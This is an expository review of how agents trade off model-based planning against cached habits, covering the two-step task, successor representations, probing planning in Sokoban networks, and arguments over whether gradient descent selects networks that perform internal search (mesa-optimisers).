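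In their 2018 chapter, Kool and colleagues argue that earlier theories of arbitration do not predict this result. The argument works well against theories based on uncertainty or reliability, because multiplying the rewards by five doesn't make either system's predictions more accurate relative to the other's. *The Mixed Instrumental Controller* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Chersi, 2013) describes a model related to the VPI rule, in which a single controller either acts on cached values or improves them by mental simulation, depending on whether the value of the information exceeds a fixed threshold. Kool and colleagues extend their argument to both models, because planning in each still depends on uncertainty in the cached values, which they say the stakes do not alter.

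This claim is too strong. The VPI is an amount of reward, so it grows with the stakes even if the agent's uncertainty about the options stays the same relative to their values. In the worked example, multiplying all the values by five raises the expected gain from 0.5 to 2.5. The cost of planning depends on a running average over many trials, which a cue on the present trial hardly affects. At 0.3 per second, the cost is 0.6, so the agent would plan at high stakes but not at normal stakes. The only extra assumption is that the agent scales its stored values when it sees the cue. A fixed threshold in place of the running average gives the same result.

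The null result in the original task is harder to explain with the VPI rule. The rule assumes that a search will return the true values, so it predicts more planning at high stakes in that task too, even though planning doesn't help there. The result would fit the rule only if the expected gain were so small that five times as much was still less than the cost of planning. The experiment therefore challenges the assumption of perfect information, but the evidence is largely a null result from 100 people.

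Unlike high stakes on a single trial, a high average reward discourages planning, because the agent forgoes more reward for each second it spends thinking. Boedecker and colleagues used a modified VPI rule to model the finding that promising people larger rewards can worsen their performance on complex problems. Whether more reward encourages planning should therefore depend on whether it comes from the present decision or from everything else the agent could be doing.

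### The cost of deciding whether to plan

Deciding whether to plan also takes computation. If that computation takes much effort, the agent would first need to decide whether to do it, and so on without end. Kool and colleagues raise this regress as an objection to any rule that calculates the value of information before each choice. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (2016) also calls such calculations notoriously challenging, and notes that existing models either assume perfect information or use approximations.

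Keramati and colleagues have a partial answer. When the stored distributions are bell-shaped, a short formula gives the VPI directly from means and variances already in the cache. Updating the distributions takes more computation, but this happens after the action and does not delay it. The regress stops as long as the formula takes much less time than a search. This does not show that brains store full distributions or calculate anything like this formula.

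Kool and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. The agent keeps a running average of the reward each system has earned in the current task, and subtracts a fixed penalty from the planning system's average. It then chooses a system by comparing the two stored results, which they call controller values. The agent can learn these values by trial and error, just as it learns the value of pressing a lever.

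Controller values also explain the experiment on stakes, if the agent multiplies the reward advantage of planning by the stakes before subtracting the cost. The regression estimates from 2016 roughly suggest that a fivefold increase in stakes raises that advantage from 0.51 to 2.55 points in the redesigned task, but only from 0.01 to 0.05 in the original. If planning cost one point per trial, it would be worthwhile only in the redesigned task at high stakes.

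The fixed cost covers effort as well as time. The chapter describes an experiment by Otto and colleagues in which people did the original two-step task while sometimes holding two numbers in memory for a second test. On those trials, their choices showed almost no sign of planning. People also tend to avoid options that demand more mental control, but will accept them for enough money.

Unlike the VPI, learned controller values are averages over a task, so they can't show that one decision deserves more thought than the last. They also change slowly, so an agent that has learned to plan in one setting will probably keep planning for a while after it is no longer worthwhile, which makes planning itself something like a habit.

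Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, found evidence of such persistence in 140 students. In the first 125 trials of the redesigned task, the pair of spaceships changed from one trial to the next 20% of the time for one group and 80% of the time for the other. Planning is more useful when the pair changes often, because a reward earned with one pair has to guide the choice from the other. The students weren't told how often the pair would change. Both groups then did another 125 trials in which the pair changed half the time. The group that had seen frequent changes was more model-based in these later trials (an effect of 0.4 standard deviations).

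The result fits controller values, since the two groups differed only in their earlier experience. It also fits the simpler explanation that one group had more practice at carrying what it learned from one pair of ships to the other, which may have made planning easier. In that case, the cost of planning or the group's estimate of it would have changed, but the learned benefit would not.

### Planning a few steps ahead

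An agent can also combine search with the cache instead of choosing between them. In the 2011 model, the search went only three steps deep and then used the cache's estimate of whatever followed. In *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019) call this scheme plan-until-habit and ask how far the search should go. A chess player does something similar when thinking three moves ahead and then judging the position at a glance, and programs that play Go at a superhuman level also combine search with stored evaluations.

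For a search two steps deep that ends in state s, the value of a path is:

V = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × V_cache(s)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards the model predicts for the two steps, and V_cache(s) is the stored value of the state where the search stops. If the predicted rewards are certain and the cached value has variance σ², the variance of the whole estimate is γ⁴ × σ². Searching one step further reduces it to γ⁶ × σ², which for γ = 0.9 is a drop from 66% of σ² to 53%. Each step replaces part of a rough estimate with a prediction from the model and discounts the rest more heavily.

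The agent decides after every step whether to take another. For each path it has begun, it calculates the value of uncertainty reduction, or VUR:

VUR = E[max(μ*, M)] − max(μ, M)

μ is the path's present estimated value, μ* is what the estimate would become after one more step, M is the value of the best alternative path, and E denotes the average over the possible results. The agent extends the path with the highest VUR if that VUR exceeds the average reward rate multiplied by the time for one step. Otherwise it stops and acts.

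Suppose the best path is worth 5 and another is worth 4, and that one more planning step would move the second estimate to either 2.6 or 5.4 with equal probability. The agent would switch paths only if the estimate rose to 5.4, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If a step takes half a second, an agent that earns 0.2 per second gives up 0.1 by planning, so the step is worth taking. At 0.5 per second it would give up 0.25, which is more than the expected gain. The calculation assumes only that one more step will sharpen the estimate, which is a much weaker assumption than perfect information. It also limits the regress, because the agent can reuse most of its earlier VURs as the tree grows. The published version applies only where the result of each action is certain.

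Training now makes the agent gradually more habitual. As the cached values become more accurate, each further step of search corrects them less, so the agent searches less deeply. More accurate values also make planning more efficient, because they determine where the agent searches. In a simulated grid of 49 squares, an agent with no experience searched almost evenly in all directions, while one with ten practice runs from each square searched mainly towards the goal.

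The scheme may also explain why people who plan a sequence of moves often abandon a branch that begins with a large loss. Earlier researchers attributed this to a reflex. Sezener and colleagues propose that a large loss leaves the branch little chance of overtaking the best alternative, so exploring it further is a poor use of time. Their simulated agent also abandoned such branches more often as the loss grew. But even with only four sequences to consider, people often missed the best one when it contained a large loss, whereas the simulated agent usually found it. The reflex may therefore still play a part.

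Keramati and others reported more direct evidence for limited planning depth in 2016, using a three-step task. People's choices reflected planning over the nearer step and stored values for the further one. Participants with 700 milliseconds to decide switched to stored values earlier in the sequence than those with 2,000 milliseconds. This follows from the scheme because each step of the search takes time.

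If planning varies in depth, an agent can be goal-directed about near outcomes and habitual about distant ones. For example, a rat that looks only one step ahead doesn't enter the magazine, because it foresees the devalued food there. But it still presses the lever, because it foresees only the state in which a pellet is waiting, and the stored value of that state is still high.

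## Telling internal search from a stored policy

Much of the evidence that people weigh the time and effort that planning takes comes from the two-step task, where researchers treat an interaction between reward and transition as a sign of planning. A stored policy can produce the same interaction. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated agents that never predict where an action will lead, and some passed the usual tests for model-based choice.

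### Fixed rules that look like planning

In the original task, the researchers' simulated model-free learner won a reward on 55.8% of trials and their planner on 55.7%, which is not a significant difference (P = .91). Animals tend to abandon strategies that earn so little for the effort, so the researchers also simulated a reduced version. In the spaceship story, each ship now reaches its usual planet on 80% of trials, and each planet has a single alien. One planet gives treasure 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swap every 50 trials. In this version, the model-free learner won a reward on 59.4% of trials and the planner on 64.9% (P < 10⁻⁶). An agent that always took the better ship would win on 68% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68).

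These changes also make the task more regular, which makes the standard analysis less reliable. Even the ordinary model-free learner showed the interaction in the reduced task. When it strongly favours the correct ship, it usually takes that ship, and the likely results are a common transition with treasure or a rare one without. It then repeats the choice, mainly because it already favoured that ship. It usually chooses wrongly when its preference is weak, and wrong choices more often produce the other two combinations. Adding a term for the tendency to repeat correct choices removed the false interaction (P = .67) but left a real one for the planner.

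Even after the correction, an agent that Akam and colleagues call "reward-as-cue" still looks like a planner. This agent treats the four possible endings of the last trial as four different situations, and learns by ordinary model-free methods which ship to take in each. It takes ship A after finding treasure on the red planet or none on the blue, and ship B after finding treasure on the blue planet or none on the red. If it takes ship A, lands on the blue planet through a rare transition and finds treasure, it will take ship B next, as a planner would.

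The rule never needs updating when the planets swap odds. While the red planet is the better one, the rule chooses ship A with probability 0.8, whichever planet the agent visited on the last trial. The agent therefore earns about 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.61, more than the ordinary model-free learner. The rule's choice depends only on the last trial, whereas a planner's estimates reflect many trials, so an analysis that includes earlier trials can tell the two apart.

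The "latent-state" agent is harder to distinguish from a planner. It assumes that the world is in one of two hidden states, in which either the red or the blue planet yields more treasure, and it estimates the probability of each from all the treasure it has found. If it starts undecided, one treasure on the red planet raises the probability that red is better from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.94 (ignoring the small chance of a swap in between). When red is probably better, it takes ship A as a stored response, without working out where the ship will go.

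This agent earned about as much as the planner and showed nearly the same pattern of choices. The researchers could still tell the two apart by fitting both models to the choices, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, whereas a person usually does about 200 trials.

Akam and colleagues don't think this undermines most of the human results, because participants hear how the task works beforehand and do too few trials to learn such rules. But people may learn them with long practice. After substantial extra training, a demanding second task no longer disrupts people's apparently model-based choices, as one would expect if they had replaced planning with a stored rule.

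Researchers have also given the task to language models. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) concluded from GPT-3's choices that it takes a deliberate, model-based approach. *CogBench* (2024) scores the "model-basedness" of language models on the same task, in runs of 20 rounds with fixed transitions. Twenty rounds are too few to learn a reward-as-cue rule by trial and error, but a model may have learned a similar rule from text, so the score can't show whether the model predicts where each choice leads.

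### Reversing the transitions

Both fixed rules depend on ship A remaining the usual way to reach the red planet. Suppose the experimenter occasionally reverses the transitions, so that ship A now usually flies to the blue planet. An agent that finds treasure on the red planet should then take ship B, but an agent with a fixed rule still takes ship A. A planner only has to revise its estimate of where each ship goes. A stored policy could also handle reversals, but it would be much harder to learn. It could track four hidden states, one for each combination of better planet and current routes, but it would then have to combine where the agent found treasure with which ship took it there.

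In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021), Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues trained 17 mice on a version with such reversals. The mice adjusted somewhat faster when the transitions reversed than when the rewards did (time constants of 17.6 and 22.7 trials). They also behaved very differently in a version with fixed transitions, which suggests that the two versions call for different strategies.

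Reversals also change the pattern of choices that planning produces. If routes can change, a common transition is evidence that the agent picked the right ship, so a planner becomes more likely to repeat a choice that led to a common transition. The mice showed this effect, but they showed no reliable interaction between the last trial's reward and transition (p = .79). The model that best fitted their choices combined model-based and model-free control.

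Even a very large set of choices may not distinguish planning from a stored policy when transitions are fixed. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, recorded more than 181,000 trials from 18 mice and could not tell from the choices whether the animals were planning or applying a fixed rule to a hidden state. They then measured dopamine activity. A standard model-based learner values the two reward ports separately, so a reward at the upper port does not change its estimate of the lower one. If the learner treats both ports as controlled by a single hidden state, a reward at the upper port reduces the estimated value of the lower one. Dopamine responses to the lower port did fall after a reward at the upper port, and vice versa.

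The mice had evidently inferred a shared cause. But a planner could use the same inference to value the ports and then work out which first choice leads to the better port, so this result doesn't show how the mice made that first choice.

### Storing predictions instead of values

A successor representation falls between a cache and a model. For each action, it stores how often the agent can expect to visit every later state. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define it for action a in state s and a later state x as:

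M(s, a, x) = expected number of future visits to x, with later visits counting for less

The agent gets the value of an action by multiplying each expected count by the reward now available in that state:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, x) × R(x)

After pressing the lever, a trained rat visits S1 once, then enters the magazine and visits S3 once, where it gets its pellet. If we ignore the discount for later visits, pressing the lever is worth R(S1) + R(S3) = 0 + 1 = 1. If the pellets become worthless, R(S3) drops to 0, and so does the value of pressing the lever. The rat passes the devaluation test by adding up a few stored numbers, without searching through any actions.

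The successor representation does worse when the transitions change. Suppose the experimenter puts the rat directly in S1, and it discovers that entering the magazine now leads to the empty S2. A tree search would use this discovery the next time the rat faced the lever. The successor representation still predicts that pressing the lever leads to S3, and the rat has to press again before the prediction changes. The agent learns these predictions through the same kind of gradual updates that produce cached values.

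The predictions also depend on the policy the agent followed while learning them. Suppose the food moves from S3 to S2, which the rat can reach by pressing the lever twice. Pressing the lever is still a good first move, but its stored value is 0, because the trained rat always went on to S3. Carvalho and colleagues see such values as a good first guess that the agent must correct as its policy changes.

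The reduced two-step task can't distinguish an agent that uses a successor representation from one that plans. With one alien per planet, the successor representation of a ship is the probability of reaching each planet, so both agents calculate value the same way. Reversing the transitions doesn't help, because there is only one step to relearn. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need a longer task in which the agent discovers a change somewhere other than at its first choice.

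The fixed rules fail after a different kind of change. If the two planets held different kinds of treasure and one kind became worthless, a reward-as-cue agent would still return to the planet where it last found treasure. The table compares what the agents do after a change, before they relearn anything.

| Agent | What it stores | Choices in the two-step task | If a reward becomes worthless | If a later transition changes |
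|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache | a value for each action | model-free | acts as before | acts as before |
| Reward-as-cue | an action for each ending of the last trial | look model-based | acts as before | acts as before |
| Latent-state | an action for each hidden state | look model-based | acts as before | acts as before |
| Successor representation | expected visits to later states | look model-based | adapts | acts as before |
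| Tree search | a model of transitions and rewards | model-based | adapts | adapts |

An agent with a successor representation counts as goal-directed under the devaluation test because its choice depends on the current value of the expected outcome. But it doesn't form a plan when it chooses, so passing the test is weaker evidence of search than the original pairing of goal-directed control with tree search suggests.

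### A network trained without a model

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang and colleagues used a model-free algorithm to train the connections of a recurrent neural network, which carries internal activity from one step to the next, over many episodes of a two-step task. Each first-stage action led to its usual second-stage state 75% of the time, and this never changed. One second-stage state gave a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%, and the better state varied at random between episodes. The trained network could therefore work out the better state within an episode from the rewards it received, without further changes to its connections.

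The network's choices showed the model-based pattern almost perfectly. This is good evidence that how a network learned doesn't determine how it chooses. *Been There, Done That* (2018) goes further and reports that the network learned to carry out model-based control, and calls this a remarkable result for model-free training.

The choices don't support that conclusion. Because the transitions never changed, the network could have inferred which state was more likely to give a reward and applied a stored response, as the latent-state agent does. This inference is easy. If both states are equally likely to be the better one at first, a single reward makes it 90% likely that the agent has found it. Wang and colleagues themselves note that the pattern has other explanations, citing Akam and colleagues.

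Another of their experiments makes a stored response more plausible. They trained networks to choose between two options whose reward probabilities always added up to one, so each outcome was informative about both options. The networks learned to use this regularity. When the two probabilities were independent, they did worse than networks without that training. A network that learns one fixed regularity could well learn fixed transitions too. Reversing the transitions within episodes would have been a better test of planning.

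### Plans, look-ahead and search

When researchers can't tell from an agent's choices how it makes them, they need criteria for what happens inside it. Bush and colleagues look for separate evidence of each of their three conditions for planning: internal activity that corresponds to future actions or their effects, signs that the agent avoids or improves bad plans, and changes in behaviour when the researchers alter a plan.

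*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) studies a network that plays a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The paper defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents its plan if a simple model can read the plan from the network's internal activity, and if editing that activity changes the network's actions to match the edited plan. The paper's definition of search also requires the network to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value.

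Some networks meet one set of criteria but not the other. A network that drafts a route, detects that it runs into a wall and repairs the faulty part meets the criteria of Bush and colleagues, because it forms a plan and evaluates it. Under the definitions of Taufeeque and colleagues, it doesn't search unless it also compares rival routes. A network that produces one good route straight from the position and follows it has a plan under Taufeeque and colleagues' definitions, but it fails Bush and colleagues' criteria because it evaluates nothing. Both groups studied the same kind of Sokoban network, and their disagreement over whether it searches is partly about definitions.

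Look-ahead is internal computation about future states along at least one line of action. Search always involves look-ahead, because an agent must predict the outcomes of plans to compare them, but an agent can also look ahead along one line without comparing it to anything. Bush and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say that earlier work on a chess network found evidence of look-ahead but did not examine a wider capacity to plan. An agent that uses a successor representation does not look ahead when it chooses, because it made its predictions during learning.

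### Direct and amortised optimisation

Another distinction concerns when the work of finding a good answer takes place. *Conjecture's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from an AI safety company, contrasts two ways of producing an output y for a problem x:

Direct: y = the candidate with the highest score on problem x

Amortised: y = f(x), where training has fitted f to good solutions of many earlier problems

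A direct optimiser works out its answer afresh for each problem, while an amortised optimiser does most of the computation during training and reuses what it learned on later problems. With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best solution to the problem, but an amortised optimiser still only makes the best prediction it can from the solutions it was trained on, which may not include one good enough for a new problem.

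Many systems combine internal search with a stored policy, as in the plan-until-habit scheme. A system with a successor representation stores learned predictions of future states and weighs rewards when it chooses.

Conjecture classes model-free reinforcement learning as amortised optimisation and model-based planning as direct optimisation. For a neural network, this describes the training method better than the trained network, because the best way to fit the target function may be to build a direct optimiser inside the network. A network that searches for outputs that score well on an objective it represents internally is called a mesa-optimiser.

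### Testing the definitions

A chess grandmaster with one second to move probably relies on heuristics. Years of play, including many hours of slow analysis, have taught her which moves look right, so her choice is amortised, meaning that it draws on earlier search rather than new search. If she recognises an opening and remembers the next five moves, she has a plan that she didn't search for. If she thinks of one move and pictures her opponent's reply, she is looking ahead, but she is searching only if she also compares where that line and another would lead. A strong player might manage this within a second, so we can't tell from the time limit alone whether she searched.

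Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations, shows that a method can optimise directly, without search. For example, if x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2y = 4, so y = 2 and x = 3. These values also minimise (x + y − 5)² + (x − y − 1)², so the method has found the best-scoring answer without trying any others. It computes the answer from the particular equations it is given, so if the 5 becomes a 7, the same steps give x = 4 and y = 3.

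The method therefore doesn't search, but it can adapt to a new target immediately. Some researchers use "search" more broadly, for any general procedure that takes an objective from a wide class and returns something that scores well on it. That definition is useful to someone who wants to redirect a network, but it doesn't distinguish networks that compare alternatives from those that don't. A network that fails a test for search may still optimise when it chooses.

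Someone could run a planner on every position in a small game and copy its moves into a lookup table. The table would make the same moves as the planner without looking ahead or searching. If the game's objective changed, the table would still return the old moves, as would the network that emulates a planner.

A richer table might store the planner's whole sequence of moves for each position. An agent that follows the stored sequence has a plan, and editing the entry changes what the agent does. The agent would meet Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan without evaluating anything, so evidence of such a plan can't by itself establish that an agent is searching.

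### What probes and interventions establish

Researchers looking for a plan in a network usually start with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given piece of information from the network's internal activity. Bush and colleagues used linear probes, which add up the activities using learned weights. For each square of the board, their probes predict the direction in which the player will next step onto it or a box will next leave it, if either happens.

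A probe might predict well by computing the answer from the position rather than reading it from the network's activity. To guard against this, Bush and colleagues limited their smallest probes to 160 parameters and trained comparison probes on the raw board. If the probes trained on the network's activity do much better than those trained on the board, the network has probably made the information available.

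The network may still not use that information. In a study by Taufeeque and colleagues, a probe predicted the player's direction reasonably well, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 72 out of 100. But editing the activity the probe read changed the player's moves as intended in only 7% of cases.

A failed probe is also limited evidence. Bush and colleagues tested whether their network stores a list of its next ten actions. Linear probes predicted these actions only slightly better from the network's activity than from the raw board. They took this to falsify the hypothesis, but strictly it only counts against a list that a linear probe can decode.

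Interventions test whether the network uses what the probe reads. The simplest kind adds the probe's weights for the desired answer, w, to the activity g:

g′ = g + w

Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change to the network's activity that would raise the probe's output to a chosen level. If the network then follows the altered plan, that activity influences its behaviour in the expected way. Bush and colleagues repeated their interventions with random weights of similar size to check that the effect didn't come from disturbing the network in general.

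Failed interventions are harder to interpret than successful ones. A weak edit may leave the plan in place, while a strong one can push the activity so far outside its normal range that the network acts at random. An edit to one square may also conflict with the network's unchanged representation of the others.

A successful intervention can have more than one explanation. Changing the network's activity for the next move might affect only the choice of that move and leave any plan unchanged. A more informative test is to edit a step well in the future and check, before the network reaches it, whether the rest of the plan changes to fit. Such a change would still show only that the network builds a consistent plan.

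Evidence for search would have to include at least two competing plans, a value for each, and a demonstration that editing those values changes which plan the network follows. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such values with a probe and didn't find them. They conclude that their network doesn't search, but with low confidence, because it may evaluate its plans by some other heuristic.

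## Why training might or might not select a network that searches

Training a neural network is itself a search. A learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, adjusts the network's weights in small steps that improve its score on the training task. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this algorithm the base optimiser. It asks when the trained network will be a mesa-optimiser, a network that itself searches for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it.

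The definition concerns how a system works, whatever results it produces. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for a way to do so; its designer did. Evan Hubinger explained the reason for this choice on the podcast AXRP, saying that a network that searches and one that follows heuristics can behave identically throughout training. Since the two would then score equally well, which one training produces depends on the biases of the training process, meaning the kinds of network it tends to find among those with equal scores. The definition also depends on the meaning of "search", and *Searching for Search* argues that researchers don't yet know what that word covers.

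### Tuning responses or building a search

Some tasks don't require search. For example, a few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network can learn those rules instead of learning to search. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to become more useful as the situations in a task become more varied, and they offer a toy model to show why.

They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of options still under consideration. Training can spend its bits on tuning a response to each situation, or on building a search procedure that the network then runs in every situation. Let P be the number of bits available to training and N the number of situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Let x be the optimisation the network performs for itself in each situation, and f(x) what training must spend to build a network that can do so. Each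 situation then receives:

Optimisation per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training has P bits of optimization to use across N situations. If it puts x bits into building a search that gives each situation f(x) bits, and divides the rest evenly among the situations to tune the response to each, then each situation gets f(x) + (P − x)/N bits. Training is supposed to settle on the x that makes this total largest. For illustration, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be √x. With 20 situations, tuning alone gives each one 500 bits and the best mixture gives 505, so a search is hardly worth building. With 200 situations, tuning alone gives each one 50 bits, while putting everything into search gives each one 100.

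The result depends heavily on the assumption that the situations have nothing in common. If one heuristic serves half of them, training doesn't have to divide its effort 200 ways. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable simplifications. They also point out that developers usually use far more computation to train a network than to run it, which favours heuristics.

Other conditions concern the network and the training process. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be more likely in networks that can represent many algorithms, that can store intermediate results, and that training pushes towards simple solutions. They expect it to be less likely if programmers have already supplied a search procedure. They also suggest that a network trained to predict people may learn to reason about optimisation, because people often optimise, and could then reuse that machinery.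 The main argument for expecting search has four premises:

1. The task presents more situations than training can cover or the weights can store.
2. A model of the task, combined with search, handles those situations more compactly than stored responses do.
3. The network can do enough computation in sequence to run the search.
4. Gradient descent can reach this solution by small improvements.

### When stored responses run out

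Chess has far too many positions to list in a table, but a neural network can give similar responses to similar positions, including ones that weren't in its training. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* gives AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft at a very high level, as an example of a system that probably doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts. Variety therefore makes search worthwhile only if heuristics can't handle it well. Vendrov accepts that this may be the case in randomised mazes, which have few regularities to exploit.

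*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) proves that a task with simple rules can require a very complicated policy. In the paper's task, the state is a number between 0 and 1. One action doubles the number and drops any whole part, which shifts its binary digits one place to the left. The other action does the same and then adds 2^−H, where H is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The agent earns a reward of about 1 whenever the first binary digit is 1, so it should use the second action to turn distant 0s into 1s before they reach the front.

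A graph of each action's effect has at most three straight pieces. The best policy depends only on digit H + 1 of the state, but that digit flips back and forth as the state increases, so the policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, or 2,048 for H = 10. Dong and colleagues show that any policy earning at least 92% of the best possible reward needs exponentially many pieces, and that no network of fixed depth can represent such a policy unless its width also grows exponentially. A planner that uses a learned model of the two actions avoids this problem. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly proves that, for some tasks, a simple circuit can compute the reward but no circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can compute the optimal values.

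These theorems often support the case for internal search less than they seem to. Dong and colleagues' planner runs outside the network and can call the model as many times as it needs. A shallow network that searched internally would still have to produce the same complicated policy, and the theorem rules that out for any shallow network of reasonable width, whatever it computes. A deeper network could produce the policy, but not necessarily by searching. It could double the number H times, dropping the whole part each time, and read off the first digit. It would then be looking ahead along one line of action without comparing it with any other.

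### Storage in a small grid

A network might save space by storing a model instead of a separate policy for each destination. For example, suppose an agent in a grid of 100 cells can move up, down, left or right, except where walls block it. A policy table for one destination needs 100 entries, one move for each cell. A transition table, which records where each of the four moves leads from each cell, needs 400 entries but serves every destination. The transition table therefore takes less space when there are more than four destinations. For all 100 destinations, the policy tables need 10,000 entries in total, while the transition table still needs 400.

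Counting entries ignores their size. A policy entry names one of four moves, which takes 2 bits, while a transition entry that could name any of the 100 cells takes about 6.6. The transition table therefore takes as many bits in total as 13 policy tables. But in an ordinary grid, a move either reaches the neighbouring cell or hits a wall, so each transition entry needs only one bit, and the table takes as many bits as two policy tables. The network also has to store the search procedure, but only one copy of it.

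Searching saves storage but takes more computation. A policy table needs only one lookup, while a search five moves ahead has up to 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences to consider. Many of those sequences lead to the same cells. A search that merges them never has to examine more than 100 cells, but it must keep track of the cells it has already reached.

Compression can favour the stored policy too. If the grid has no walls, the rule "move towards the destination" replaces all 10,000 policy entries and needs no search. The transitions may also be harder to store than the policy. Dong and colleagues note that part of the state can be arbitrarily complicated while having no effect on reward, like a television playing in the corner of a maze. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the extreme case of a task with complex transitions and no reward, where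 every policy is equally good. A network that searches can avoid storing some of these transitions, because it needs to predict only what affects reward.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that a decision based on a world model's predictions can never be better than the best decision based directly on the model's inputs, because the predictions are computed from those inputs. The theorem compares decision rules that use the same information, regardless of how large a network each rule needs. The best direct rule for a large maze might need far more weights than a world model and a search, so any advantage of search has to come from limits on what a network can store and learn.

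### Short programs and fast programs

Compactness makes training more likely to select a network that searches only if training favours compact solutions. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it generally does, and give the example of a network trained on a single long maze. A list of all the correct turns would be long, while a program that can solve any maze is fairly short. With enough pressure towards short descriptions, training might produce a general maze-solver even though the network has seen only one maze.

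Vendrov objects that this argument treats gradient descent like a human programmer. Programmers like short programs because their time is scarce, and the shortest program for a hard problem is often a search that takes a very long time to run. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation whose size is already fixed. He imagines a network with at most 50 steps in sequence and 100 million multiplications and additions in each. A search would use part of that computation, and a collection of heuristics might do more with the same amount.

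John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, argues that training is more likely to find compact policies because more settings of a network's weights produce them. If a policy depends on fewer weights, more of the weights are free to vary. Suppose that each weight that matters must lie within a particular tenth of its range. A policy that depends on three weights then occupies a thousandth of the possible settings, and one that depends on five occupies a hundred-thousandth.

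Vendrov replies that training favours weights whose squares have a small sum, which isn't the same as favouring a short program. He also argues that if the volume argument were right, people should be able to compress a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but in practice they managed about half before performance dropped sharply. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, answers that the volume would already be very large if half the weights were free, and that small weights and simple programs may be related. Nobody in the exchange settles which kind of simplicity gradient descent favours, so an argument from short programs alone can't establish that training will select search.

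A preference for fast programs, by contrast, should work against search. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favour answers worked out during training, and they conjecture that the smallest circuit for a problem can never be a mesa-optimiser. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* gives a reason to doubt that conjecture. A lookup table grows with every problem added to it, while a general procedure stays the same size, so the table is larger once there are enough problems. In the comments, the post's author gives the example of finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, where it is hard to see what would beat a procedure like gradient descent. A critic there agrees that search would beat a table, but expects good heuristics to beat both.

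Ordinary training also puts little pressure on a network to be fast. The designer fixes the number of layers in advance, so the network gains nothing by finishing its useful work before the last layer.

### Enough steps in sequence

Many searches must proceed step by step, because they can't evaluate a cell five moves away until they have found a route to it. A simple search of the grid might spread outwards from the destination to all the neighbouring cells at once, using one layer of the network for each move. A five-move route would take about five layers, but a winding route could take dozens.

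Some networks can look ahead more than one move per layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer, the type of network used in language models, that can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps with k layers, or 33 steps with eight layers. Recurrent networks can instead reuse the same layers and carry intermediate results forward. This may partly explain why Guez and colleagues found recurrent convolutional networks, which apply the same local computation across the whole board, especially efficient at learning to plan.

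Search can also examine far fewer than all 1,024 sequences. Wentworth says that people planning a trip to the shops first look for a free hour and then pick a shop near wherever they will be, whereas critics picture a process that generates complete plans and throws out the bad ones. The shoppers solve a small part of the problem and use the answer to narrow the rest. Similarly, the A* algorithm for finding routes estimates the remaining distance as if there were no walls, and explores the most promising cells first. Ignoring constraints in this way, called problem relaxation, produces useful heuristics for many problems.

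This argument changed Vendrov's view considerably, and he agreed that problem relaxation is a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained networks. Wentworth had also argued that search breaks problems into smaller ones of the same kind, so training should favour one general procedure that the network can reuse. Vendrov accepted this for recurrent networks but not for transformers, which can't run the same layers again within a single pass.

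Their disagreement was partly about words. Wentworth uses "search" in the broad sense that doesn't require comparing alternatives, so a network with very good heuristics could fit his description while comparing so few plans that Vendrov would hardly call it search.

### A path of small improvements

A network that could implement a good search procedure may still never learn one. Gradient descent makes small changes, each of which generally has to improve the score. A search has several parts: a model, a way to generate plans, a way to evaluate them and a way to act on the result. If the model and the evaluator are useless until the other parts work, no small change towards search will improve the score. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability.

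In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), transformers were trained from scratch to choose the next step through a branching graph towards a target, on problems that required planning three or four steps deep. They first learned to pick any neighbour of the starting point, which is right one time in k when there are k branches. Some then switched abruptly to the full planning strategy, but others never learned it. In those that didn't, training loss kept falling while loss on new graphs rose and accuracy on them stayed at chance, which are the usual signs of memorisation.

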